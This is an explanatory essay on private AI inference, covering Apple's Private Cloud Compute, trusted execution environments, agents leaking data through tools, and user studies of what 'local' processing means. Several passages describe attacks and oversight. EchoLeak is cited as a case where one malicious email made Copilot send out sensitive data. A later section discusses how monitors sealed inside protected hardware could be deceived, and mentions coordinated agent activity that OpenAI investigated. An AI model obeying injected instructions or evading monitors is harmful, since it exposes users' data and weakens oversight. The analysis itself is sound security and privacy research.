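Apple publishes the software that runs on the nodes and a log of measurements that Apple can't alter without detection. It also offers a virtual research environment that runs a lightly modified copy of the software on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced that these resources were open to anyone, and Kovacs reported rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws.

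Private Cloud Compute offers stronger protection than a privacy policy, because if Apple wanted to record prompts secretly, it would have to put the recording software in a public log before any iPhone would send data to it. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it. A device may therefore trust software that outside researchers can't inspect yet, and some spying could in principle begin and end before they read the code.

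The code is also hard to read because Apple releases source code for only some components. The rest comes as compiled programs, without the labels that help people understand them. Researchers can't rebuild the programs from source to confirm that they match the released code.

Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices do follow the published protocol, but that the servers' handling of tokens differs from Apple's description:

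- They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times before it stopped working.
- Tokens from a different Mac worked, although Apple's documentation describes a check that each one-time token came from the device's long-lived token.
- The node didn't check the signature on the long-lived token. The published source code contains this check, but it seems to be switched off.
- An extra value stored with each one-time token makes it possible to tell which requests came from the same long-lived token. Only the node handling a request receives everything needed to do this.

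None of these let the researchers read anyone else's data, and an attacker would still need valid one-time tokens. The switched-off check is the most interesting because the code was public and the node passed attestation, yet someone who read the source would still have been wrong about what the server did.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young has also examined part of the system. Its report for the year to April 2026, which Apple (2026) published, covers the process of preparing servers for use but not how the AI service handles requests.

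### How the design differs from an ordinary TEE

A company that rents a confidential virtual machine can keep the cloud provider's hypervisor out and still let administrators in. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their cloud programs. A Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary command to open a shell inside the virtual machine and read its contents. The hardware is working as intended, since the command comes through software that the machine's owner installed. They propose attesting the individual application as well as the virtual machine, and releasing decryption keys only to that application.

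Apple removed the shell altogether. In the original version of PCC, Apple makes the chip, signs every program that may run on the node and publishes the whole software stack, rather than relying on a protected region within an otherwise ordinary server. Users have fewer companies to trust, but they still have to trust Apple as the manufacturer, because a hidden flaw in the chip wouldn't appear in the software log.

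In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding work, including agents that use tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. Its additions to the ordinary confidential computing package are mostly about not having to believe any single supplier:

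- The public log covers the host's firmware and operating system as well as the software inside the protected virtual machine.
- A separate ledger lists every piece of Google hardware in the service, so a device can reject a machine that isn't on it.
- Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation has to rest on at least two independent manufacturers.

Apple said that these protections would arrive gradually over the summer preview, so early users didn't necessarily have all of them.

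Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, and devices check the servers by attestation before sending data. Google has published the architecture, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed a defined part of it. The main difference for a user is that Private AI Compute has to keep data from a single company, Google, that controls both the software and the building. On PCC's Google machines, Apple controls the software and Google controls the building, so each is a partial check on the other.

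Confidential computing reduces GPU throughput. Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H200 with confidential computing on and off. They measured a throughput overhead of 62.8% when the GPU handled one request at a time, falling to 35.0% when it handled 64 together. The application-level protection they added on top had no measurable overhead. A busy service would be nearer the lower figure, but even that is a substantial expense for a company with thousands of GPUs. Apple gives no comparable figure for PCC.

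### Physical attacks

Intel's and AMD's TEEs are vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025, a group led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with current DDR5 memory. It required physical access, administrator-level control of the machine's software, and equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including Intel keys that sign attestation reports. They then used stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, which depends on the processor's protection. Another attack that autumn, Battering RAM, used a device costing about $50 but targeted older DDR4 memory.

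Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the products to withstand physical attacks like these. That matches their published threat models, and an ordinary criminal would have trouble getting into a guarded data centre. But the reply is rather unsatisfying for users, who use a TEE to avoid trusting the company that hosts the machine. That company has physical access to it.

Leaking an attestation key is worse than leaking one conversation, because someone with the key may be able to sign a report for a machine that has no protection, and a remote device would accept it. Checking the report against an expected measurement doesn't help if the attacker can copy that measurement into the forged report.

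Apple's design accounts for physical attacks more thoroughly than most, and its threat model for PCC includes someone with physical access who can defeat some of the hardware's protection. Apple photographs the components of its own nodes at high resolution before sealing them, fits a tamper switch, and inspects them again at the data centre with an outside observer present. TEE.fail didn't test Apple's chips. PCC on Google Cloud uses Intel TDX, so a stolen Intel key is relevant there, but a forger would also have to get past the hardware ledger and the second manufacturer's attestation. Those measures should make forgery much harder. They offer less protection against someone who reads the memory of a genuine machine already in the ledger. The main defence in that case is that the attacker can't choose whose requests reach the machine.

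### Whose secrets the hardware protects

People often describe a model as "running in a TEE" without saying what is protected from whom. PCC protects a user's data from the operator. A TEE can also protect a developer's weights from whoever hosts them, whether that is a cloud company or the user. Forough and colleagues list these as separate goals, input confidentiality and model confidentiality, and a system can achieve one without the other. For example, an AI company could keep its weights in a TEE on rented servers and still read every prompt.

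*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pursues the second goal on a personal device. The system runs the agent's scaffold, its model and each outside application in separate confidential virtual machines. Each supplier checks its own virtual machine by attestation before sending in its weights, instructions or code. The virtual machines communicate through memory that the device's operating system can't read. The user sees requests and answers as usual but can't copy the model.

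This changes the usual picture of a local agent. If a hosted model moved onto a phone in this form, the phone's owner would physically possess the weights but might be unable to access them. The laptop argument relied on the weights being in another building.

In tests of two agents and two models, AgenTEE's end-to-end overhead stayed below 5.15%. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, a chatbot's median response time rose 4.2%, from 277.8 seconds with its parts running as ordinary processes to 289.6 seconds in AgenTEE. But chips with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which AgenTEE needs, weren't on sale, so the researchers used a prototype on a small hobbyist board. The long response times reflect how slow the board was. The tests also involved no GPU, and the overhead on an H200 suggests that results for a large accelerated model could be quite different.

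Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks. This omission matters more on a phone than in a data centre, because the person with the most to gain from extracting the weights may own the phone and have years to try.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a platform for running many customers' agents on shared cloud machines. Omega isolates agents, models and user data from one another and from the host, and it attests each component so that every party can check the ones it relies on. Beyond isolation, it provides a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. For example, an owner might allow an agent to read a customer database but not to email its contents. Omega enforces these rules inside the protected environment, so the cloud operator can't secretly switch them off.

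### Data that leaves through a tool

PCC can handle all the work of summarizing a note, but an agent usually can't finish its work there. In *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green imagines asking an assistant to arrange a business dinner for six. The assistant reads old messages to find out when people are free, and learns that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan pepper. It also finds a conversation about Mike's affair. It then has to find a restaurant.

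If the agent makes a tool call that sends thirty facts about the guests to a search service, that service can read all of them, even though the TEE kept the messages from the operator during inference. How much leaks depends on how well the model limits the query to what the search needs. Green's worry is strongest where the company that designs the agent also runs the search engine and sells advertising, because it would profit from an agent that sends detailed queries.

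A commenter on Green's post disputes his account of Siri, saying that the phone coordinates each request, the agents have no access to the public internet, and general knowledge comes from an index that Apple maintains. The commenter had lost track of the sources for these claims. If the commenter is right, the dinner example overstates the danger for Siri, though the restaurant would still have to receive a booking somehow.

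Apple's 2026 security guide shows that PCC now does somewhat more than return single answers. A list of the guide's contents captured by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, includes a "PCC Agent", which coordinates tools across several nodes, and a "Multi-Turn Agent", which keeps a connection open through a conversation and carries limited state between requests. In these cases, a node that the phone has already checked can check other nodes on its behalf, so the phone doesn't check every machine itself. Apple calls this transitive trust.

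Apple originally promised that PCC would retain no user data in any form after responding. Carrying state between requests stretches that promise, so Apple encrypts the key-value cache. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, explain that PCC can't read the cache between turns unless the user's device supplies the keys. This is a reasonable compromise, since the alternative is to reprocess the whole conversation each turn. But anyone assessing the system now has to ask where the encrypted cache is stored and when it is deleted, which hardly mattered when each request was single and stateless.

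Chung and Badhe also distinguish three places where a tool can run. PCC can send the work to another of its own nodes, where the data stays under the same protection. It can have the user's device run the tool, which returns the data to that device. Or it can call an outside service, whose own rules then apply. Apple's devices can produce a report that shows where requests went and what the agent sent to external tools. The report helps users find out what happened, but it doesn't warn them beforehand or show how long the recipient will keep the data.

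Cryptography can reduce some of these leaks. Apple's guide describes private information retrieval, a way to fetch a record from an outside server without revealing which one. This works for looking up a landmark in a photo, but not for booking a table, because the restaurant needs the name and the time.

### Private processing and appropriate use

Chung and Badhe's main argument applies even if no data leaves the device. Running a model locally determines where the computation happens, but not which files the assistant reads, what it concludes from them, what it remembers, or what it does next. Their example is a meeting assistant that combines calendar entries, email, drafts and inferred facts. A user who let it read the calendar probably didn't mean to let it connect an appointment with a private email and mention the result in a message to a colleague.

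The same goes for PCC, whose protection starts after the phone has assembled the request. Even perfect encryption and attestation would not show whether the phone had included one relevant email or the whole inbox. An update can also change how much the phone includes without changing where the computation runs.

To make such claims checkable, Chung and Badhe graded the public documentation of four systems from 0 to 3 on five questions. They gave PCC 2 for retention and 1 each for limiting data, keeping contexts separate, and accountability. They marked its handling of tools and fallbacks as undetermined. Microsoft's Recall received the same grades, even though it stores searchable snapshots of a user's screen on the computer, while PCC deletes requests. The grades are therefore not much use by themselves, and Chung and Badhe say that the evidence behind each one matters more. Both work at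 Google, which competes with Apple. Their study includes one of Google's on-device systems but leaves out its Private AI Compute, and they did not test any of the products.

The argument doesn't depend on the grades, and it seems right. It also explains why attestation can't show that an agent is safe. A measurement identifies the program and perhaps the weights, but the agent's decisions also depend on everything it reads, including a stranger's email. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw through which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Copilot running in a TEE would have passed attestation before, during and after such an attack, because its software wouldn't have changed.

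A rule system such as Omega's, or a credential vault outside the sandbox, can block some of those decisions. Attestation then lets a remote user verify that the rules are in force, but somebody still has to write rules that anticipate what the agent might be tricked into doing.

### Monitoring an agent that the operator can't read

OpenAI now monitors its research models' reasoning, and the investigators of the July attack learned the most from transcripts. An operator that can't read prompts has neither the reasoning nor the transcripts. If a criminal used a private service to plan a break-in, the operator would see only encrypted traffic and its size. Victims could report the attack, but the operator would have no record to trace it with.

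The conflict comes from hiding user data, not from using a TEE. A developer that uses a TEE only to protect its weights from a cloud host can still send prompts to its own monitors.

Apple can still stop some misuse that it cannot see. It can limit how many tokens a device receives and block a device's long-lived token. It put that token inside the encrypted request so that nodes could act on abuse, but it hasn't turned this on. The missing signature check that Dittmar and colleagues found would weaken this measure. Apple also used to restrict PCC to its own apps, mostly for narrow jobs like summarising. The researchers got around this restriction on their own Mac by switching off a system protection, and built a general chatbot. In 2026 Apple began letting outside developers choose PCC for their apps, so narrow uses are becoming less of a safeguard.

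One proposed solution is to put the monitor inside the protected environment. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how this could work. After the main model writes an answer, a second model, the monitor, judges whether it leaks sensitive input. The hardware then signs a record linking the answer to the monitor's identity and verdict. If the monitor finds a leak, a third model rewrites the answer, and the hardware signs a record of that too. The records contain fingerprints instead of the text, so an outsider can confirm that the right monitor checked the right answer without seeing either.

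That monitor looks for leaks, but the same arrangement could include one that looks for attack commands or fraud. It could block a dangerous answer without revealing the user's request to anyone. In clear cases, this would preserve privacy and a good deal of safety, but it would require running a second model.

The signature proves that the monitor ran, not that its verdict was correct. Text that deceives the main model might also deceive the monitor. When an operator can read the conversation, a person can review doubtful cases, and staff gradually learn from false alarms what to ignore. Inside a TEE, nobody can do that review unless the system releases the text. OpenAI's staff misjudged the June alert even though they could inspect the message board behind it, and they would have had less evidence with only a verdict.

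Coordinated misuse is even harder to detect. Many of the notes that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July would have meant little on their own. A monitor that discards each request after checking it can't detect a pattern across requests. Letting it retain requests across users would recreate, in a protected form, the store of conversations that PCC was built to avoid.

Somebody also has to decide what the monitor reports and to whom. Green points out that an agent with access to all of a person's messages could report suspected crimes to a company or government, and that it would differ from a helpful assistant mostly in its instructions. Publishing the monitor would let researchers notice a new instruction. Publication would reveal less about a change to the monitor's weights, since nobody can tell what a model will flag by reading its weights. It would also give attackers a copy to practise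 on.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) instead proposes letting the provider disclose user data, provided it declares the disclosure in a log that it can't secretly alter. Staff could then investigate a serious alarm, but they would leave evidence that they had done so. The proposal assumes the provider wants to keep its users' trust and will avoid misconduct that leaves a trace. A provider could still fill the log with entries only it can decrypt, and the proposal relies on fear of later scrutiny to prevent this. Users would also have to distinguish a missing record from an ordinary crash, and the two may look the same from a phone.

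## What users think "local" means

Some chatbots have a setting that keeps the model's computation on the user's own phone or laptop. In principle this is about the strongest privacy setting available, because the company never receives the user's data and so can't read or leak it. But Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked people about nine settings in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, and this one ranked last for making them willing to use a chatbot.

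### "Local-only processing" as a privacy setting

Kwesi and colleagues checked which privacy and security settings 87 chatbot apps offered. They then recruited 354 US adults who used a chatbot for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant read short scenarios about four of nine settings. For each setting, they rated how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel, and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be. They also explained their ratings in their own words.

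The scenario for "local-only processing" told participants they could control whether the AI's computations ran on their device or in the cloud. In 33 responses, people were confused about what this meant. One thought it was "the option to pick up the convo on another device", which is syncing, almost the reverse of local-only processing. Another thought it was a speed feature. A third believed it decided "whether or not AI uses cloud-based knowledge", which confuses where a model runs with what it can look up. Whether a model can search the web depends on whether its scaffold gives it a search tool, not on whether it runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

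Kwesi and colleagues may overstate the case when they suggest that participants have no framework for telling local from cloud processing. If participants were split evenly across the scenarios, about 157 saw this one, so at most a fifth of them expressed confusion. But people can misunderstand a setting without saying so. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed two or more multiple-choice checks on what the settings did, which probably removed some of the most confused people.

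The odds of a higher rating for willingness to use the chatbot were a quarter as large with local-only processing as with a button that deletes a conversation. Kwesi and colleagues call this a decrease, but they compared local-only processing with the delete button, not with having no setting. Local-only processing may still have made some people more willing to use the chatbot.

Participants who understood the setting often expected a weaker model. One liked that the chatbot wouldn't use the cloud but worried that "maybe it wouldn't be so smart?" Twenty-two participants assumed that local processing meant less capable AI. They were mostly right, given the expensive hardware that OpenClaw's maintainers recommend for local models. Explaining local processing more clearly might therefore not raise the setting's helpfulness rating, and might even lower it.

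Many participants were also less worried about the company than about people at home. One wanted protection from a "snoopy spouse", and another said that close family knew the phone's password. Deleting a conversation stops someone holding the phone from reading it, but processing it on the phone does not. Some participants may therefore have been right to prefer deletion.

Kwesi and colleagues recommend replacing the phrase "local-only processing" with "Your conversations never leave your device". The new wording is much easier to understand, but it is also a broader promise. The setting determines where the model runs, but the phone might still back up the conversation to a cloud account, and an agent might put part of it into a web search or an email. A company would have to prevent all of that to use the new wording honestly. The researchers didn't test the wording, and their participants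 were responding to imagined chatbots, not choosing settings while upset.

People can also be unaware that a model is running on their device. For *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) extracted image-recognition models that the Instagram and TikTok apps run on users' phones, and let 21 social media users try them. Participants hadn't known when the models ran or what they produced. They had expected the companies to analyse things they shared deliberately, such as posts and likes. TikTok's model estimated age and gender from the camera image without notifying the user, and Instagram's scored a single picture against more than 500 concepts.

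Participants reacted badly to TikTok analysing camera frames without notice, but they disagreed about whether local processing made this more acceptable. This fits Chung and Badhe's argument that where a computation runs doesn't determine whether it is appropriate. Eight of the 17 participants who answered a later survey said they had changed their behaviour.

### Companies missing from the drawings

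A chatbot that calls outside services involves several companies, and users may not think of all of them. To find out which ones people do think of, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 US adults to book a hotel in New York with two chatbots and then draw where their data had gone. The resulting paper is *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*. (This is a different group from the one that tampered with OpenClaw's memory.)

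The participants used Google's Gemini, which searched through Google Hotels, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which searched through Expedia. The researchers supplied the prompts, a shared account and fake personal details, and stopped each participant just before the booking went through. They sorted the drawings into four kinds by the chatbot's role.

| Role of the chatbot | Path of the data | Drawings of Gemini | Drawings of ChatGPT |
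|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | User, chatbot, parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | User, chatbot, parent company, booking service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | User, chatbot and parent company as one, sometimes a booking service | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | User, chatbot, booking service | 9 | 21 |

All 21 participants left OpenAI out of the data path they drew for ChatGPT, and nine left Google out of the path for Gemini. These drawings show the chatbot passing data to the booking service as if nobody operated the chatbot. The operator's servers actually receive whatever the user types before the booking service receives anything. Some participants who included Google still treated Gemini as a separate organisation. One thought Google had stricter rules for personal data than Gemini did.

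The omission went along with less worry about privacy. Twenty participants had concerns about Gemini, but only five did about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think the Expedia logo helped reassure people by showing a familiar company handling a familiar job. But ChatGPT also gave people a link to finish booking on Expedia's site, while Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself. Six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked for anything sensitive. The difference in concern may therefore have had as much to do with the booking process as with who was in the drawing.

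Wang and colleagues consider all four kinds of drawing incomplete or inaccurate. For an earlier paper, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users and found mistaken ideas among them about how ChatGPT produces answers and learns from users' data. Most of the 19 didn't know they could refuse to let OpenAI train on their conversations.

The drawings mostly show companies rather than machines, so they reveal little about where people think the computation happens. They still matter for oversight, because someone who leaves OpenAI out of the drawing may not think of it as a company that keeps the conversation or could cut off the model. The interviews didn't cover the possibility of cutting off the model.

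### Explaining protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is harder to picture than a phone or a company. *"You do understand that people don't trust technology?"* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a few sentences of explanation can help people understand TEEs and feel more comfortable with them, using two surveys with 966 US adults in total from the first half of 2024. Only about 7% of the people surveyed had heard of TEEs.

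The researchers wrote 12 explanations, each two or three sentences long. The first sentence introduced a TEE as a hardware feature, as something to trust, or only in general terms. The second described its protections in either technical or plain language. Half of the explanations had a third sentence, which warned that other software on the same computer could behave maliciously.

The first survey had 469 participants. Each read one explanation and imagined two situations, joining a medical study and buying a smart home device. In both, their personal data would be in the cloud, protected by a TEE. Participants then answered ten true-or-false questions.

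Using plain language and naming the threat helped most, each mainly with the question it addressed most directly. Plain language helped people work out who could access the data, and the effect was statistically clear in one of the four versions of the scenarios. Naming the threat helped them see that a TEE protects against malicious software, and that effect was statistically clear in three of the four.

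People recognised a TEE's features better than its limits, correctly answering 86.5% of the questions about features and 71.5% of those about limits. For example, 87.2% knew that the research or development team could access the data, but only 57.2% realised that the same team could steal it for personal gain. That is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing on a true-or-false question. McCall and colleagues point out that the explanations contained most of the answers about features, while the questions about limits required people to draw conclusions. The gap may therefore be partly because the questions about limits were harder.

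The explanations had much less effect on comfort. In every scenario, between 20% and 22.4% of participants were definitely willing to take part or buy the device, and between 24% and 28.3% thought their data would be completely safe. The only statistically clear difference came from plain language, which affected how safe participants felt their data was in one scenario.

In the second survey, some participants received information about TEEs and others did not. Among the informed participants, 80.3% said the TEE made them feel that their data was at least somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of the others. But the information had no clear effect on whether people wanted to use the service or thought their data would be safe overall.

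Their questions help explain why. People asked who was on the team, how long it would keep the data and whether anybody might sell it. A TEE couldn't settle those questions, because the teams in these scenarios had legitimate access, so it was reasonable for participants to keep worrying. The result may not carry over to a service like Private Cloud Compute, which is designed to keep out its own operator. A description of that protection would address more of what these participants feared, but McCall and colleagues didn't test one.

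In the second survey, some participants could read answers to common questions about how TEEs work. This extra detail improved scores on several questions about features but lowered them on some questions about limits, perhaps because it made the technology sound more powerful. The name also put some people off. One participant doubted that the data would be secure, "especially with the words 'trusted environment'".

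McCall and colleagues expected a larger effect on comfort because Musale and colleagues had found that people were more comfortable with home devices collecting their data when a TEE protected it. McCall and colleagues think the results differ because the earlier study asked about specific conditions for sharing data, while theirs asked about comfort and safety in general.

### Local and central differential privacy

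Older evidence comes from a related technique, differential privacy, which adds random noise to data or results so that others can learn little about any one person. The local version adds the noise before an organisation collects the data. In the central version, the organisation collects accurate data and adds noise only to what it publishes.

Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Models Matter*. They asked 698 US adults to imagine giving their medical records to a non-profit for research. Each participant read one of eight explanations of either the local or the central version, and judged whether five groups could learn their medical history: hackers, police with a court order, the non-profit's employees, partner organisations, and viewers of its published charts. None of these groups could under the local version, but all except the chart viewers could under the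 central version.

Participants who read about the local version got 1.17 fewer of the five questions right, after adjusting for the explanation they read and their internet skills. They still trusted the organisation more, with 1.70 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating, according to the results table. The paper's text gives 1.97, probably by mistake, since the table lists that number for a different effect. These participants were also more willing to share their records.

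The local version's lower comprehension score may reflect general pessimism as much as confusion about when the noise is added. Someone who assumed that everybody could see their records would get four questions right under the central version and none under the local one. Because the local version protected against all five groups, every mistake about it underestimated the protection. The higher trust therefore didn't come from people believing in protection they didn't have, as some did with TEEs.

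The explanations that worked best listed who could and couldn't see the data. Adding such a list raised scores by about one question out of five compared with an explanation from earlier research. Without the list, descriptions of the process and metaphors about disguises didn't clearly help. Smart and colleagues had also tried diagrams in interviews, but dropped them after five of eight participants called them confusing. Agent designers might likewise do better to list who receives each kind of data than to say that the agent runs locally.

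This experiment doesn't show how people understand the word "local", because its explanations described the process without relying on that label. Local differential privacy also differs technically from local-only processing, since it lets data leave the person's control, though only in an altered form, whereas a model that processes data locally doesn't need to send it anywhere.

### What nobody seems to have asked about agents

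These studies provide fairly good evidence that people need more than a label to understand local processing or a TEE, and that understanding a protection doesn't necessarily make them comfortable. None of the studies involved an agent that edits files or runs commands, so they can't show how many users of a coding agent think the model is on their laptop. They also don't show whether a better explanation would change what people do, since most of the evidence comes from imagined situations. The participants were all in the United States, and the methods ranged from drawings to true-or-false tests. In their workshop proposal, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) warn that such different methods make results hard to compare.

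Nobody seems to have published a study asking users or developers where they think an agent runs, or what they think would stop if they stopped it. The closest evidence on developers comes from *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents such as Claude Code. These practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as outputs, changed files and logs. They were less sure how an agent made decisions or used data out of view.

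This habit probably encourages people to think of the agent as a local program, since they see the work happen on their screen and don't see the model's endpoint. That is an inference, because Salerno and colleagues asked how well people understood what agents did on their computers and did not ask whether they knew which computers were involved.

The nearest evidence on stopping is *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), which describes people using an agent that operates web pages. Seven of them lost track of whether it was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them, even though they watched it attentively. One mistook a machine-readable description of the page for the agent's reasoning. If people can't tell whether the agent in front of them has stopped, they may well miss a process it started in the background.

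Researchers also use the word "local" loosely. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a laboratory study of students using OpenClaw, describes OpenClaw as an agent that "runs locally on the user's own machine". In an ordinary installation, the model runs elsewhere. A reader could easily conclude from the description that their documents stay on the machine. Little was at stake in this study because the students worked with made-up documents.

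The missing study wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could let developers use a coding agent for ten minutes, ask them which machines now hold the contents of a particular file, and compare their answers with a record of network traffic. To study how developers stop an agent, researchers could have it start a test server, ask the developers to shut the agent down, and see who checks whether the server is still running.

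### A mistaken precaution: an illustration

Sanchez and colleagues give an example of a belief that could cause real harm. Many programmers use a program called Git to track changes to their projects. A file named .gitignore lists the files Git should leave out of a project's history, and a programmer might assume that a coding agent can't read those files. The case below is a hypothetical based on that belief.

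Suppose a programmer has a project folder on a laptop, with a database password in one file and 200 customer records in another. The programmer lists both files in .gitignore so that Git won't upload them to GitHub, then starts a coding agent on the laptop. The programmer reasons that the agent works on the project, the project is what appears on GitHub, and the sensitive files are therefore safe.

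But .gitignore affects only Git. The agent's commands run under the programmer's account, which can open both files. When a test fails to connect to the database, the agent opens the password file to check the settings, and the scaffold sends the contents to the model provider with its next request. The agent then opens the customer records to see how they are laid out, and those go to the provider too. The precaution worked as designed and kept the files off GitHub, but the programmer hadn't considered that data could also leave through the agent's requests to the provider.

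Experience could reinforce the mistake. Some search tools skip ignored files by default, so the programmer may have watched the agent search the project several times and never mention either file. Someone who learns about agents from what they can see, as the practitioners in Salerno's study did, would see this as confirmation.

The same belief would have been correct in one of Anthropic's cloud sessions, which normally start from the copy on GitHub. The ignored files never reached GitHub, so the agent could not have opened them. Running the agent on the laptop exposed them.

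A better precaution is to limit what the agent's commands can reach. The programmer could use invented customer records, give the agent a password that opens only a test database, and run it in a sandbox that can't read the real files. If the agent has already read the real files, stopping it won't undo their transfer to the provider. The programmer can change the password to make the copied one useless, but for the customer records can only find out what the provider has kept and ask it to delete them.
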